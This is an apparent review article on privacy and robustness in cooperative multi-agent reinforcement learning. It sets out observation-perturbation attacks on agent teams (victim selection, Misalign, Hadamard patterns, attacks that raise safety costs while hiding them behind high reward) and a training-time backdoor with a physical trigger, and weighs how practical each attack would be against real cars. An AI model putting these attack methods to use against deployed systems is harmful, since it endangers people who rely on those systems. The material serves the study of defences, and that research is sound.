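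That calculation assumes a fixed data set, but agents that learn action values keep recent episodes in a replay buffer, where new episodes replace old ones. Calculating privacy loss over the whole training run would count updates made before an episode entered the buffer or after it left. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 episodes, training makes 100,000 updates, and one new episode arrives per update. Each episode is then exposed to only 1,000 updates, so by the square-root rule its privacy budget should be ten times smaller than a calculation over the whole run would suggest.

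The justification comes from Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2021), in *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy*. Two computations with a budget of 1 each cost 2 if they use the same record, but only 1 if they use separate sets of records. What matters is therefore the largest number of computations that touch any single record. Gohari and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for the whole run:

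$$\tilde\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon(B)}{k}, \qquad \tilde\delta = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

Here $B$ is the number of episodes the buffer holds, $\varepsilon(B)$ is the accountant's budget after $B$ updates, and $k$ is the average number of new episodes per update.

Dividing by $k$ seems to shrink the privacy budget too much. An episode goes through about $B/k$ updates before it leaves the buffer, so by the square-root rule its budget should shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$. With $k$ = 4, the formula quarters the budget, while the rule only halves it. The two agree at $k$ = 1, but the paper doesn't state the value of $k$ in its experiment.

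Another option is to use each record only once. In *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) train a single agent with noisy gradients and discard each user's trajectory after one update, so the trajectory's privacy loss can't build up. They warn that methods that store and reuse data need a more careful analysis. Discarding data means the agent must collect new experience for every update, which is quick in a simulator but slow with real cars.

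### A test with three marines

Gohari and colleagues tested PE-VDN on 3m, a StarCraft II map where three marines controlled by the agents fight three controlled by the game. Each agent observes 30 numbers and chooses among nine actions, according to *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

With local training and secret sharing, the team won about as often as with ordinary value decomposition and more often than agents that learned separately, so the shared total helps on this map. With DP-SGD at ε = 2.90 and δ = 0.00049, the team reached about 80% of the original win rate.

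Training with noise was unstable. Whenever the network reached a new highest win rate in a periodic test, Gohari and colleagues saved it as an "anchor" and penalised later networks for moving away from it. The win rate still swung widely during training, so the 80% probably describes the best saved network.

At ε = 2.90, an observer who starts at even odds on whether an episode was in the training data could become about 95% certain. The guarantee is also narrower than it may seem:

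- It covers a finished network but not the totals exchanged during training, which the agents compute from real histories without noise.
- It relies on observers not knowing which episodes were in each batch, but PE-VDN broadcasts the batch's episode numbers to the whole team.
- Each episode affects all three networks through the team error, and the formula has no term for the number of agents. For someone who watches all three agents, adding up the budgets gives 8.7.

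The protected record is one episode, which for a car might be one trip. *Preserving Expert-Level Privacy in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how to protect a person's whole contribution in single-agent training by treating everything from one demonstrator as a single record and letting each demonstrator supply at most one step to a batch. A fleet could treat drivers the same way, but it would then have far fewer records, and DP-SGD needs many. Gohari and colleagues did not face this shortage because they could simulate as many battles as they needed.

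The map is also very easy. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) left 3m out of its final list of 14 test maps. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained agents that could see only the time step and their own ID number. On the easy maps, these agents did as well as agents with normal observations, because the battles always start the same way and a memorised sequence of actions is enough to win. If that is also true of 3m, the noisy networks needed to learn little about reacting to their observations. A junction where cars arrive unpredictably would be a much harder test of that ability. So the experiment shows that the three layers can work together, but the 80% result is a poor guide to how much privacy would reduce performance elsewhere.

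### When the team's value is not a sum

Value decomposition can also be a bad fit for the task. In a two-agent example from *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), the first agent chooses between two games. One game always pays 7. In the other, each agent picks action A or B, and the team gets 8 if both pick B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A sum of one value per agent can fit these payoffs no better than 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5. A team trained with value decomposition therefore underestimates the 8 and chooses the game that pays 7.

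The QMIX method learns to get the reward of 8. It replaces the sum of the agents' values with a mixing network, which combines them in a non-linear way but never lets the total fall when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore still pick its own best action. QMIX also beat value decomposition on StarCraft maps, especially the harder ones.

The gradient shows why QMIX is harder to make private:

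$$\frac{\partial \Delta^2}{\partial \theta_i} = -2\,\Delta\, \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\, \frac{\partial Q_i(h_i, a_i)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

With a plain sum, the middle factor is always 1. In QMIX, it depends on every agent's value and on the full state, which other networks use to compute the mixing weights. At the junction, that state includes every car's position. Rashid and colleagues suggest that a manager could run the mixing network, receiving only action values from the agents and returning gradients. The agents would then keep their histories private, but the manager would still need the full state and would see each agent's values separately. In current practice, the mixing network often receives even more. In *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026), it receives the team's full joint trajectory during training.

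Secret sharing doesn't extend easily to this calculation. Agents can add two hidden numbers by adding the pieces they hold. But if one number is split into $x_1 + x_2$ and the other into $y_1 + y_2$, their product is

$$x_1y_1 + x_1y_2 + x_2y_1 + x_2y_2$$

The first agent holds $x_1$ and $y_1$, and the second holds $x_2$ and $y_2$, so neither can compute the two middle terms, $x_1y_2$ and $x_2y_1$, alone. Cryptographic protocols can compute them, but each multiplication requires extra communication, and a mixing network has many multiplications as well as nonlinear functions. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2024) similarly notes that secret sharing can be efficient but suits only certain kinds of computation. Gohari and colleagues left QMIX to future work, and there seems to be no published version of their method for it.

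### Averaging with neighbours or through a server

Agents can also approximate the team's value by repeated averaging. In *Networked Agents in the Dark*, Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) let each agent compute a training target from its own reward and observations. Several times per batch, each agent then replaces its target with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' targets. The agents also average their network weights, but they never send observations.

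With an actor-critic algorithm, this method did about as well as central training on four of six tasks and came close on the other two. With Q-learning, it scored 5% to 9% below ordinary value decomposition on three fruit-gathering tasks and 32% below it on a pursuit task, but somewhat higher on two other tasks. However, neighbours see each other's targets unencrypted. Secret sharing could probably hide the targets, since averaging them only requires their sum.

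Sending data only to neighbours may not keep it from the rest of the team. *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) limits the exchange of policy weights and other sensitive values to immediate neighbours, to reduce exposure. But each agent also keeps estimates of the other agents' values, and the paper proves that these estimates converge to the true ones. The method needs this convergence to work, but it also lets an agent learn sensitive values of teammates it never contacts directly.

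Federated training can use masks to hide individual updates from the server. In *Federated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving and Energy-Aware Resource Management* (2025), each pair of agents uses a shared key to generate the same random number, which serves as the mask. One agent adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If the updates are 7 and 12 and the mask is 40, the server receives 47 and −28, which add up to the same total, 19. The server never receives an individual agent's unmasked gradient, which the inversion attacks on household robots relied on.

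Masking needs much less traffic than PE-VDN. Once the agents have agreed on keys, each sends one masked update every few episodes, and the mask doesn't make the update longer. But if an agent disconnects before sending its update, its masks don't cancel, and the total is useless unless the other agents can reconstruct them. The server also averages whole networks, so the method suits agents that do the same job. It doesn't give them the team error that PE-VDN uses to coordinate their learning.

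### Encrypting the training itself

In *A Privacy-Preserving Distributed Training Framework for Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2021), agents share one middle layer of their networks and keep the other layers private. They send encrypted gradients for the shared layer through an anonymous forwarder. The forwarder cannot read the gradients, but every other agent can decrypt them, so a curious collaborator sees them in full.

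Shi tested the framework on two agents that each balanced a pole on their own cart, so they shared knowledge but didn't act as a team. Over ten runs, their average score passed 120 within 30 rounds of training, while an agent that trained alone hadn't reached 100 after 200 rounds. The shared layer has only 512 connection weights, so each gradient is small. To protect against collaborators, Shi suggests differential privacy or pruning the network but tests neither.

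Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it can't decrypt. In *Efficient Implementation of Reinforcement Learning over Homomorphic Encryption*, Suh and Tanaka (2025) explain that the main difficulty for reinforcement learning is comparing encrypted numbers, which standard algorithms must do repeatedly to find the highest-valued action. They therefore use a type of reinforcement learning that needs no comparisons. Their encrypted version learned a small grid world with an acceptable error, but with only one agent. PE-VDN also has to find the highest-valued action for every record, but each agent does this on its own unencrypted data before the secret sharing starts, so the only computation the agents do jointly is addition.

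## How can small changes to one agent's observations defeat a whole team?

A small change to an agent's inputs can reverse its choice between two actions, and if the team's reward depends on acting together, one reversed choice can lose all of it. In a StarCraft test from 2020, altering the observations of one agent in a team of five cut the team's win rate from about 99% to zero. However, the changes in that test were not all small, and most attacks of this kind need access that an outsider would struggle to get.

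### Reversing one choice

Suppose an agent senses four numbers and prefers action A to action B by

$$d(x) = 0.5x_1 - 0.8x_2 + 0.4x_3 + 0.3x_4$$

It picks A whenever $d$ is positive. An attacker who may move each input by up to η lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With η = 0.16:

| Input | Weight | True value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
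| $x_2$ | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| $x_4$ | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Preference for A | | 0.30 | −0.02 |

Changing each input lowers the preference by η times the size of its weight. These sizes add up to 2, so the preference falls by 2η, and any η above 0.15 reverses the choice.

The direction of each change matters as much as its size. If the attacker moved every input up or down by 0.16 at random, only one of the 16 possible combinations would reverse the choice. For $n$ inputs with weights of similar size, the worst combination has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a typical random one, or about ten times for the 96 inputs in the StarCraft test.

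A neural network's preference isn't linear, but its gradient shows how strongly each input affects the preference at the current point, so the attacker can use it in place of the weights:

$$x' = x - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x [Q(x, A) - Q(x, B)]\big)$$

The gradient changes as the inputs move, so stronger attacks take many small steps. They recompute the gradient after each step and pull back any input that has moved more than η from its original value. This method is called projected gradient descent.

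In a team of two agents, each agent chooses target A or target B, and the team receives 10 if both choose the same target and nothing otherwise. Both agents prefer A. An attacker alters the first agent's inputs, so that agent switches to B, while the second agent, which still has accurate inputs, stays with A. The team's reward falls from 10 to 0. An agent working alone that earns 10 from A and 9 from B would lose only 1 through the same mistake.

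### Which wrong action does the most damage?

The attacker has to choose an agent, a moment and a wrong action, and the action is the hardest to choose well. The lowest score from the victim's own network is a poor guide to which action will harm the team most. The networks learned these scores in games where every agent picked its best action, so their predictions become unreliable once one agent stops doing so. Harm also builds up over time, since a step that is harmless at first may put the victim where it can do serious damage later.

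*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attack on a cooperative team of this kind. First, the attacker learns which actions do the most harm by using reinforcement learning to train a policy for the victim to minimize the team's total reward, while the teammates keep their usual policies. The attacker then alters the victim's observations so that the victim's real network picks the harmful policy's actions.

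They tested the attack on 2s3z, a StarCraft map where each side has two Stalker units and three Zealot units. The victim was one Stalker in a team trained with QMIX. To compare ways of choosing the wrong action, they first controlled the victim directly for 500 games per method.

| Victim's actions | Average team reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
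| Lowest score in the team's mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Lowest score in the victim's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned | 9.39 | 0% |

When the victim took the lowest-scored actions, it walked away and hid, and was still alive when its team lost. Under the learned policy, the victim hid until its team was nearly beaten, then walked towards the enemy and was killed too. Sometimes it also lured teammates out of position.

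The table shows more about this team's fragility than about how much learning improves an attack. Random actions by one unit already reduce the win rate to 3.4%, so a cleverer attack could lower it by at most another 3.4 percentage points. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the other four units would win without the fifth, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes simply from losing a fighter.

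### Forcing the victim to take it

The second step of the attack changes two inputs at a time, because changing one often raises or lowers the values of all the actions together. A healthier unit, for example, can expect a better result whatever it does. The attacker looks for the pair of inputs that most raises the value of the wrong action while lowering the others, and repeats this until the victim switches to that action. If that fails, the attacker tries again with bigger changes. Over 100 games, the team won none and its average reward fell to 9.4, almost the same result as when the attacker controlled the victim directly.

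The changes were not small by the standard of η. They added up to an average of 8.3 across 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1, equivalent to moving four inputs from one end of their range to the other. When the attack could change inputs only in steps of 0.1, it often could not force the learned policy's actions because they were too far from the victim's preferences, and the team still won 83% of its games. At the same step size, targeting the action that the victim's own network scored lowest reduced the team's win rate to 2%, so the best action to target depends on how much the attacker can change the inputs.

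Steering the victim toward a particular action also matters. A simpler attack that only pushed the victim away from its first choice did less harm than random actions, with the team still winning 28.7% of games. The victim's second choice is probably often nearly as good as its first.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same test, altering one Stalker's observations on 2s3z, and reports that its attack reduces reward more than an earlier attack designed for teams.

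### Changing the victim from step to step

An attacker that can reach several agents can pick a new victim at every step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a policy to do this in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*. Their attack, AdapAM, uses the game state to select the agent whose mistake would hurt most, then selects the wrong action for that agent.

AdapAM records what the victim agents observe and do, and trains substitute networks to imitate them, without using the victims' own networks. It then calculates the smallest change to an observation that makes the substitute take the wrong action, and shows the altered observation to the real agent. This works if the substitute and the real agent's network make similar mistakes.

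Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM in eight environments. The table gives the team's win rate in four of them, and the third column shows the win rate under Lin and colleagues' attack.

| Task | No attack | One fixed agent, altered observations | One fixed agent, direct control | AdapAM | Random changes to every agent's observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 agents (8m) | 100% | 32% | 25% | 0% | 6% |
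| StarCraft, 9 agents (1c3s5z) | 100% | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| StarCraft, 27 agents (27m_vs_30m) | 94% | 47% | 39% | 28% | 23% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% | 21% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

AdapAM did more harm by altering the observations of a well-chosen agent than another attack did by taking full control of a fixed one. The choice of victim can therefore matter more than the degree of control over it. The larger team resisted the attack better, but it still lost most of its games even though only one of its 27 agents was under attack at any moment.

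The random changes in the last column moved inputs by 0.31 to 0.40, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for AdapAM. They look just as effective as AdapAM, but the table doesn't compare the attacks at an equal η. A detector that flags unusual actions also detected AdapAM less reliably. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.36 to 0.71 for AdapAM and 0.82 to 0.92 for the random changes.

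These results are less informative about when to attack, because AdapAM altered an observation at every step. Chen and colleagues also limited it to a share of the steps, and it still beat the other attacks in nearly every case. But AdapAM doesn't learn when to leave the observations alone. In the game with two targets, an attack would achieve nothing once both agents had committed to a target, so good timing could make an attack much harder to notice without weakening it.

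### Attacks that need very little information

AdapAM counts as a black-box attack, but during training the attacker needs to see the full state, every agent's observations and actions, and the team's reward, and to control the victims. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) examines how much harm an attacker can do with only the agents' observations.

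Their first attack, Misalign, makes the agents disagree about their surroundings. Agents in the same place usually observe related things, so a network $f$ can learn to predict agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ from the others' observations $o_{-i}$. The attacker trains $f$ on recorded observations, then looks for changes $\delta$ that make its predictions as wrong as possible:

$$\max_{|\delta| \le \eta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\| f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\|^2$$

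In StarCraft, a team wins by concentrating its fire on the weakest enemy. If an attacker makes each agent think a different enemy is the weakest, the team spreads its fire and takes longer to kill any of them. The attacker only needs to know that the agents have to agree, not how they choose their actions.

Their second attack, Hadamard, doesn't read the observations at all. It adds or subtracts η from every input in a fixed pattern, such as this one for four agents with four inputs each:

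| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +η | +η | +η | +η |
| Agent 2 | +η | −η | +η | −η |
| Agent 3 | +η | +η | −η | −η |
| Agent 4 | +η | −η | −η | +η |

For any two agents, the attack shifts two inputs in the same direction and two in opposite directions, so the agents' errors are at right angles. For example, if two robots have to catch the same object, one might look for it too far north and the other too far east.

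Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents gather food on a grid, six with warehouse robots and six in StarCraft. Misalign often matched or beat an attack that imitates the agents, although it used less information. On two StarCraft maps, it nearly matched a white-box attack. It worked with observations from as few as 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of recording at one reading per second, and more data didn't reliably improve it.

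Misalign is weaker when the agents' observations have little in common, because $f$ then has little to learn from. Hadamard usually did more harm than random noise in the food and warehouse tasks, but hardly more on three of the StarCraft maps.

The harm was often modest when η was small. In the food tasks, Misalign with η = 0.1 changed the time a team needed by −6% to +34%. The increase reached 189% with η = 0.25 and 286% with η = 0.75. Delay is a realistic aim for an attacker with little information, since a team that finishes late uses more energy and computing time.

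These attacks also rely on reaching much of the team. Misalign stayed strong when the attacker altered the observations of at least half the agents, a far larger share than one agent in 27. With fewer victims, the attacker does better by choosing the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', because they hold the information that the team shares. Compared with picking victims at random, combining this rule with Hadamard's pattern lowered the team's score by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in the food tasks and by about 6 points in the other two groups. In one task where all three agents must lift the food together, choosing two victims this way lowered the score by a further 33 to 58 points.

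### Altering actions as well

An attacker inside an agent's control system might change its actions as well as its observations. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) combines the two. The attack first alters the observation to lower the critic's estimate of the team's future reward and push the agent's action away from the one it would normally take. It then alters the action the agent chooses in response.

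They tested SAJA on teams of three or six predators chasing prey, with η = 0.02 for observations and 0.05 for actions. It did the most harm to a team of three, all of them under attack, whose average reward without an attack was 194.7:

| What the attacker changes | Random changes | Changes chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 180.6 | 189.2 |
| Actions | 191.0 | 179.3 |
| Both (SAJA in the right-hand column) | 177.2 | 175.4 |

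SAJA cut the reward by 9.9%, but random changes to the same inputs and actions cut it by 9.0%. Rewards vary so much between episodes that an average over 2,500 episodes is uncertain by about 1.8, so the two results are too close to tell apart. When only observations were changed, the gradient method reduced the reward less than random changes did. A good search should rarely do worse than random changes, so this one was probably weak, and the figures may understate how vulnerable the team is.

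Guo and colleagues also found that an attacker can make smaller changes by splitting them between observations and actions. Changes of up to 0.03 to each did about as much harm as changes of up to 0.08 to actions alone.

The losses are far smaller than in StarCraft, probably because the changes to observations were very tightly limited and because predators collect reward throughout an episode. Each wrong move therefore loses them a little reward instead of a battle.

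### Danger that the reward doesn't show

Some teams are trained to earn a high reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a set limit. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) design attacks to raise the safety cost while keeping the reward high, so that an operator who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong.

Their MinMax attack allows for the teammates' reactions. If one car drives dangerously, the others may brake and prevent an accident. The attacker therefore looks for the actions that remain dangerous after the best such reaction:

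$$\max_{a_M} \; \min_{\nu_U} \; Q\big(s,\, a_M,\, a_U + \nu_U\big)$$

Here $a_M$ denotes the attacked agents' actions, $a_U$ denotes the other agents' usual actions, and $\nu_U$ is a limited adjustment by those other agents. The critic $Q$ predicts safety cost in one version of the attack and reward in another. The attacker then alters observations to induce the chosen actions, as in Lin and colleagues' attack.

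In one test, six agents controlled two robot hands that turned objects over, and each step in which a certain finger bent too far added a safety cost of 1. With η = 0.06, the team's cost rose from zero without an attack to 8.3 with one agent attacked, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three, while its reward increased slightly in all three cases. Random noise left the cost at zero. A simpler attack that aimed only for the highest predicted cost reached 18.6 with three agents, so allowing for reactions made the attack only somewhat stronger.

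A team trained with another method was easier to disrupt. Random noise on three agents raised its cost from 66 to 129, and MinMax raised it to 130. But noise lowered the reward from 526 to 497, which an operator might notice, while MinMax raised it to 538. Reward and danger can rise together because safety rules often forbid actions that would earn more reward, such as leaving smaller gaps between cars to get through the junction sooner.

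Zhu and colleagues also tested a junction without traffic lights, where the cost rises when nearby cars are on course to collide soon. They attacked one of six cars. Choosing a wrong action first and then altering the car's observations to produce it raised the cost more than altering the observations without a target action. The attack worked best when it allowed for a moderate reaction from the other cars.

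They prove a limit on the extra cost from a single attacked step. If the attacker alters $m$ agents, the extra cost is at most

$$2\,m^2\,\eta\,L\,c\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $L$ is how sharply a policy reacts to its inputs, $c$ limits how much one agent can affect the cost, and $p$ is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The square suggests that attacking more agents is worse than making bigger changes. But the square comes from a loose step in the proof. If the attacked agents switch to altered observations one at a time, each switch adds at most a fixed amount, so under the same assumptions the extra cost grows no faster than $m$ itself. The measured costs fit this better. Attacking three agents instead of one multiplied the cost by 2.6, and a square would allow a factor of nine.

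### Could anyone do this outside a simulator?

All of these tests ran in simulators, and the attackers differ greatly in what they need.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What it must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The victim's network and observations, and the team's reward in many practice games | One agent's observations, and its actions in practice games |
| AdapAM | The state and every agent's observations, plus their actions and rewards while training | Any agent's observations, one agent at a time, and actions while training |
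| Misalign | Every agent's observations | Observations of about half the team or more |
| Hadamard | The number of agents, and the number and range of their inputs | Observations of much of the team |
| SAJA | All the networks, including the critic, and the state | Observations and actions of one or more agents |
| MinMax | All the networks, including the critic, and the state | Observations of one or more agents |

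Attacks that require knowledge of the critic are hard to carry out. The critic is used only in training, so an attacker who extracts the policy from a car probably won't find the critic there. Practice is also hard to get. Chen and colleagues point out that a driver can take over from a self-driving car, which would give an attacker control of its actions, but the attacker would have to do this repeatedly while recording the rest of the fleet, or build a good simulator.

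Misalign and Hadamard avoid these problems but require an attacker with more power to alter observations. Andam and colleagues compare Misalign to an attacker who intercepts data on its way to the agents, and Hadamard to one who feeds false signals to sensors such as GPS. They don't specify how the attacker gains this access. Encryption and authentication should stop the interception but not the false signals.

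These tests also give the attacker more control than a false GPS signal would, because the attacker in the simulators can change each input separately. A false GPS signal shifts a car's apparent position but doesn't change its wheel sensor or camera readings, so a simple check might detect the mismatch. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) makes a similar point about real robots, where attackers can control only part of what the robot senses. An attacker with access to the car's computer could make all the inputs consistent, but could probably also send commands directly to the brakes.

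Speed is another obstacle, because MinMax needed about 0.6 seconds to calculate its changes for each step of the robot-hand task. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels more than 8 metres in that time, so its observations would be out of date before the attacker had altered them. Faster hardware or a network trained to produce the changes directly could shorten the delay. Hadamard avoids this delay because its pattern is prepared in advance.

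With a backdoor, the attacker avoids most of this work at the moment of attack. The attacker tampers with training so that an agent behaves normally until its observations contain a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a mark in a single observation or, as *BehaviorGuard* (2026) describes, a sequence of events over several steps. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in one StarCraft agent by retraining it with the trigger in 2% to 5% of the episodes and rewarding it for misleading its teammates. The trigger was an enemy unit making a few specific moves near the agent. On a map with eight agents, a team trained with value decomposition won 95.6% of its games before the tampering, 93.7% with the backdoor present but not triggered, and 3.1% after the trigger appeared. Two standard methods for finding tampered data failed to distinguish the triggered samples from normal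 ones. The attacker needs access to training, for example as a contractor who trains the agents, but afterwards only has to move something that the agent can see. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* demonstrates a single-agent version on a real wheeled robot, with a trigger that can be printed on paper.

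## Can training make a team resist altered observations?

Training can make a team much harder to defeat with altered observations, often with little loss of performance when nobody attacks. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, one recent method raised the team's win rate under a severe attack from 3% to 79%. But each defence works best against the kind of attack it was trained on and only partly protects against other kinds.

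### The best policy under the worst attack

A robust team is one that still does well under the worst changes an attacker may make. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, write this aim as a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\chi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[V_{\pi,\chi}(s_0)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the agents' policies, $\chi$ is the attacker's rule for altering each agent's observation within a set limit, and $V$ is the expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$. Minimizing over $\chi$ gives the most harmful attack on a given team, and maximizing over $\pi$ gives the team that does best under its own most harmful attack.

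Training a team to resist altered observations is harder than training one agent. The attacker can show each agent something different, and each agent has to act without knowing which of its teammates have been deceived. The attacker also has more options against a team. If each agent can be shown ten possible false observations, the attacker has ten options against one agent and 100,000 against five.

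Han and colleagues use a small game to show that a best policy may not exist in the usual sense. Two agents each choose between two actions. In state 1 they earn 1 if their actions match, and in state 2 they earn 1 if their actions differ. They move to the other state if their actions match and stay where they are if their actions differ. The attacker can make either state look like the other. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

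| Policy | No attack, from state 1 / state 2 | Worst attack, from state 1 / state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in state 1, differ in state 2 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Always match | 50.25 / 49.75 | 50.25 / 49.75 |
| Always differ | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Choose at random | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

No policy is best from both starting states. The agents must always choose different actions in state 2 to earn 100 from it, but they must sometimes choose the same action to earn anything from state 1. The attacker can then make state 2 look like whatever causes them to choose the same action.

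Han and colleagues also prove that there may be no equilibrium, meaning a set of policies in which no agent or attacker would gain by changing only its own. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) describes an earlier proof that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions. According to Han and colleagues, that proof requires the attacker to map states one-to-one, which amounts to relabelling them.

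The max-min aim avoids the problem by averaging over starting states. Han and colleagues prove that a policy that achieves it always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. In the example, if both starting states are equally likely, the most any policy can guarantee is an average of 50, half of what the team earns without an attacker. The attacker can limit the team to 50 by always showing the agents the same state, because agents that can't tell the two states apart earn 50 on average whatever they do.

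The proof doesn't provide a way to find the policy in a large problem. Han and colleagues' algorithm, RMA3C, gives each agent an attacker network and trains the agents to raise the team's reward while training the attackers to lower it. In a navigation task with three agents, an ordinary MADDPG team's average reward was −389 without an attack and −538 against the attackers trained alongside the RMA3C team. The RMA3C team scored −401 against the same attackers, but the test tables don't include its score without an attack. New attackers trained against the finished team might lower its reward further, just as new decoders recovered more from a finished encoder.

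### Training under attack and penalising sensitivity

Many defences for teams began as defences for single agents. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, adapted four of them to StarCraft teams:

- Gradient training alters every agent's observation with a one-step gradient attack, and the team learns from games played this way.
- Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss, which shrinks as the agent's original choice gains a larger lead over other actions under the worst allowed change.
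- ATLA trains a second set of networks to produce the changes, with the team's lost reward as their gain. The two sides take turns learning.
- PA-AD also trains an attacker, but the attacker only picks a harmful action for each agent. A gradient step then finds a change that induces the action.

Regularisation can help by shrinking the weights. In the earlier example, the agent preferred action A by 0.30, and an attacker with η = 0.16 lowered that preference by 0.32. If training kept the preference at 0.30 but cut the total size of the weights from 2 to 1.5, the same attacker could lower it by only 0.24, and the agent would still pick A.

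Guo and colleagues attacked every agent at every step. The table shows win rates on the map 3m with η = 0.2.

| Training | No attack | Gradient attack | ATLA attack | PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98% | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| Gradient training | 92% | 97% | 97% | 77% |
| Regularisation | 34% | 97% | 94% | 82% |
| ATLA | 90% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| PA-AD | 100% | 97% | 90% | 97% |

PA-AD gave the most consistent protection. On all four maps in the study, the team trained with it won every game without an attack and at least 90% of games under each attack. ATLA's attacker is hard to train because it has to learn how to change every input of every agent, and Guo and colleagues report that its training was unstable. Training against this weak attacker gave almost no protection from stronger ones. Under the gradient attack, the ATLA team won at most 3% of its games on any map.

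The regularised team's 34% win rate without an attack is odd, since it won 98% to 100% on the other three maps. Its later training took place entirely under attack, so the team may have become worse at handling normal observations.

The gradient attack adapts to each defence because it uses the gradients of the network under attack. Guo and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the ATLA and PA-AD attackers against each defended team, so those columns may understate what an adaptive attacker could do.

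### Smoothing decisions for robots on a grid

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines adversarial training and regularisation, then adds smoothing. Four robots share one network and try to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid within 64 steps, and a robot that turns the wrong way can block the others. Each robot sees a 5-by-5 window, encoded as 75 inputs that show obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal.

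The first method, Adv-PPO, starts from an ordinary team trained with PPO and continues as follows:

1. It alters about 30% of the training observations, using attacks computed on a frozen copy of the ordinary network. When Ahmed let the attacker follow the team's changing network, the team soon settled on nearly fixed actions and stopped exploring.
2. It penalises the network if its action probabilities change under random noise or under the worst change within η.
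3. It tests the team under attack at regular intervals and keeps the network that does best.

The worst-case penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{|\delta| \le \eta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ.

Randomised smoothing replaces a single decision with a vote. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common action. If that action wins with probability $p$ above one half, an attacker can't change the result with any alteration whose Euclidean length is below

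$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.9, $R$ is 0.128. This guarantee is a certificate because it holds against every attack within the limit, including attacks not yet invented.

Ahmed's second method adds a short round of training that penalises the network when $R$, estimated from four noisy copies, is too small. The table shows the share of robots that reached their goals. The 21 disturbances include gradient attacks and several kinds of random sensor noise.

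| Training | No attack | Average of 21 disturbances | Worst disturbance | Average $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO, then smoothness training | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adv-PPO, then a smoothed copy trained on its recorded runs | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The last row has the largest certificate but the worst policy, since a policy can be very stable and still choose badly. Ahmed attributes the bad choices to the copy reaching situations that the recordings didn't cover, where it had never learned what to do.

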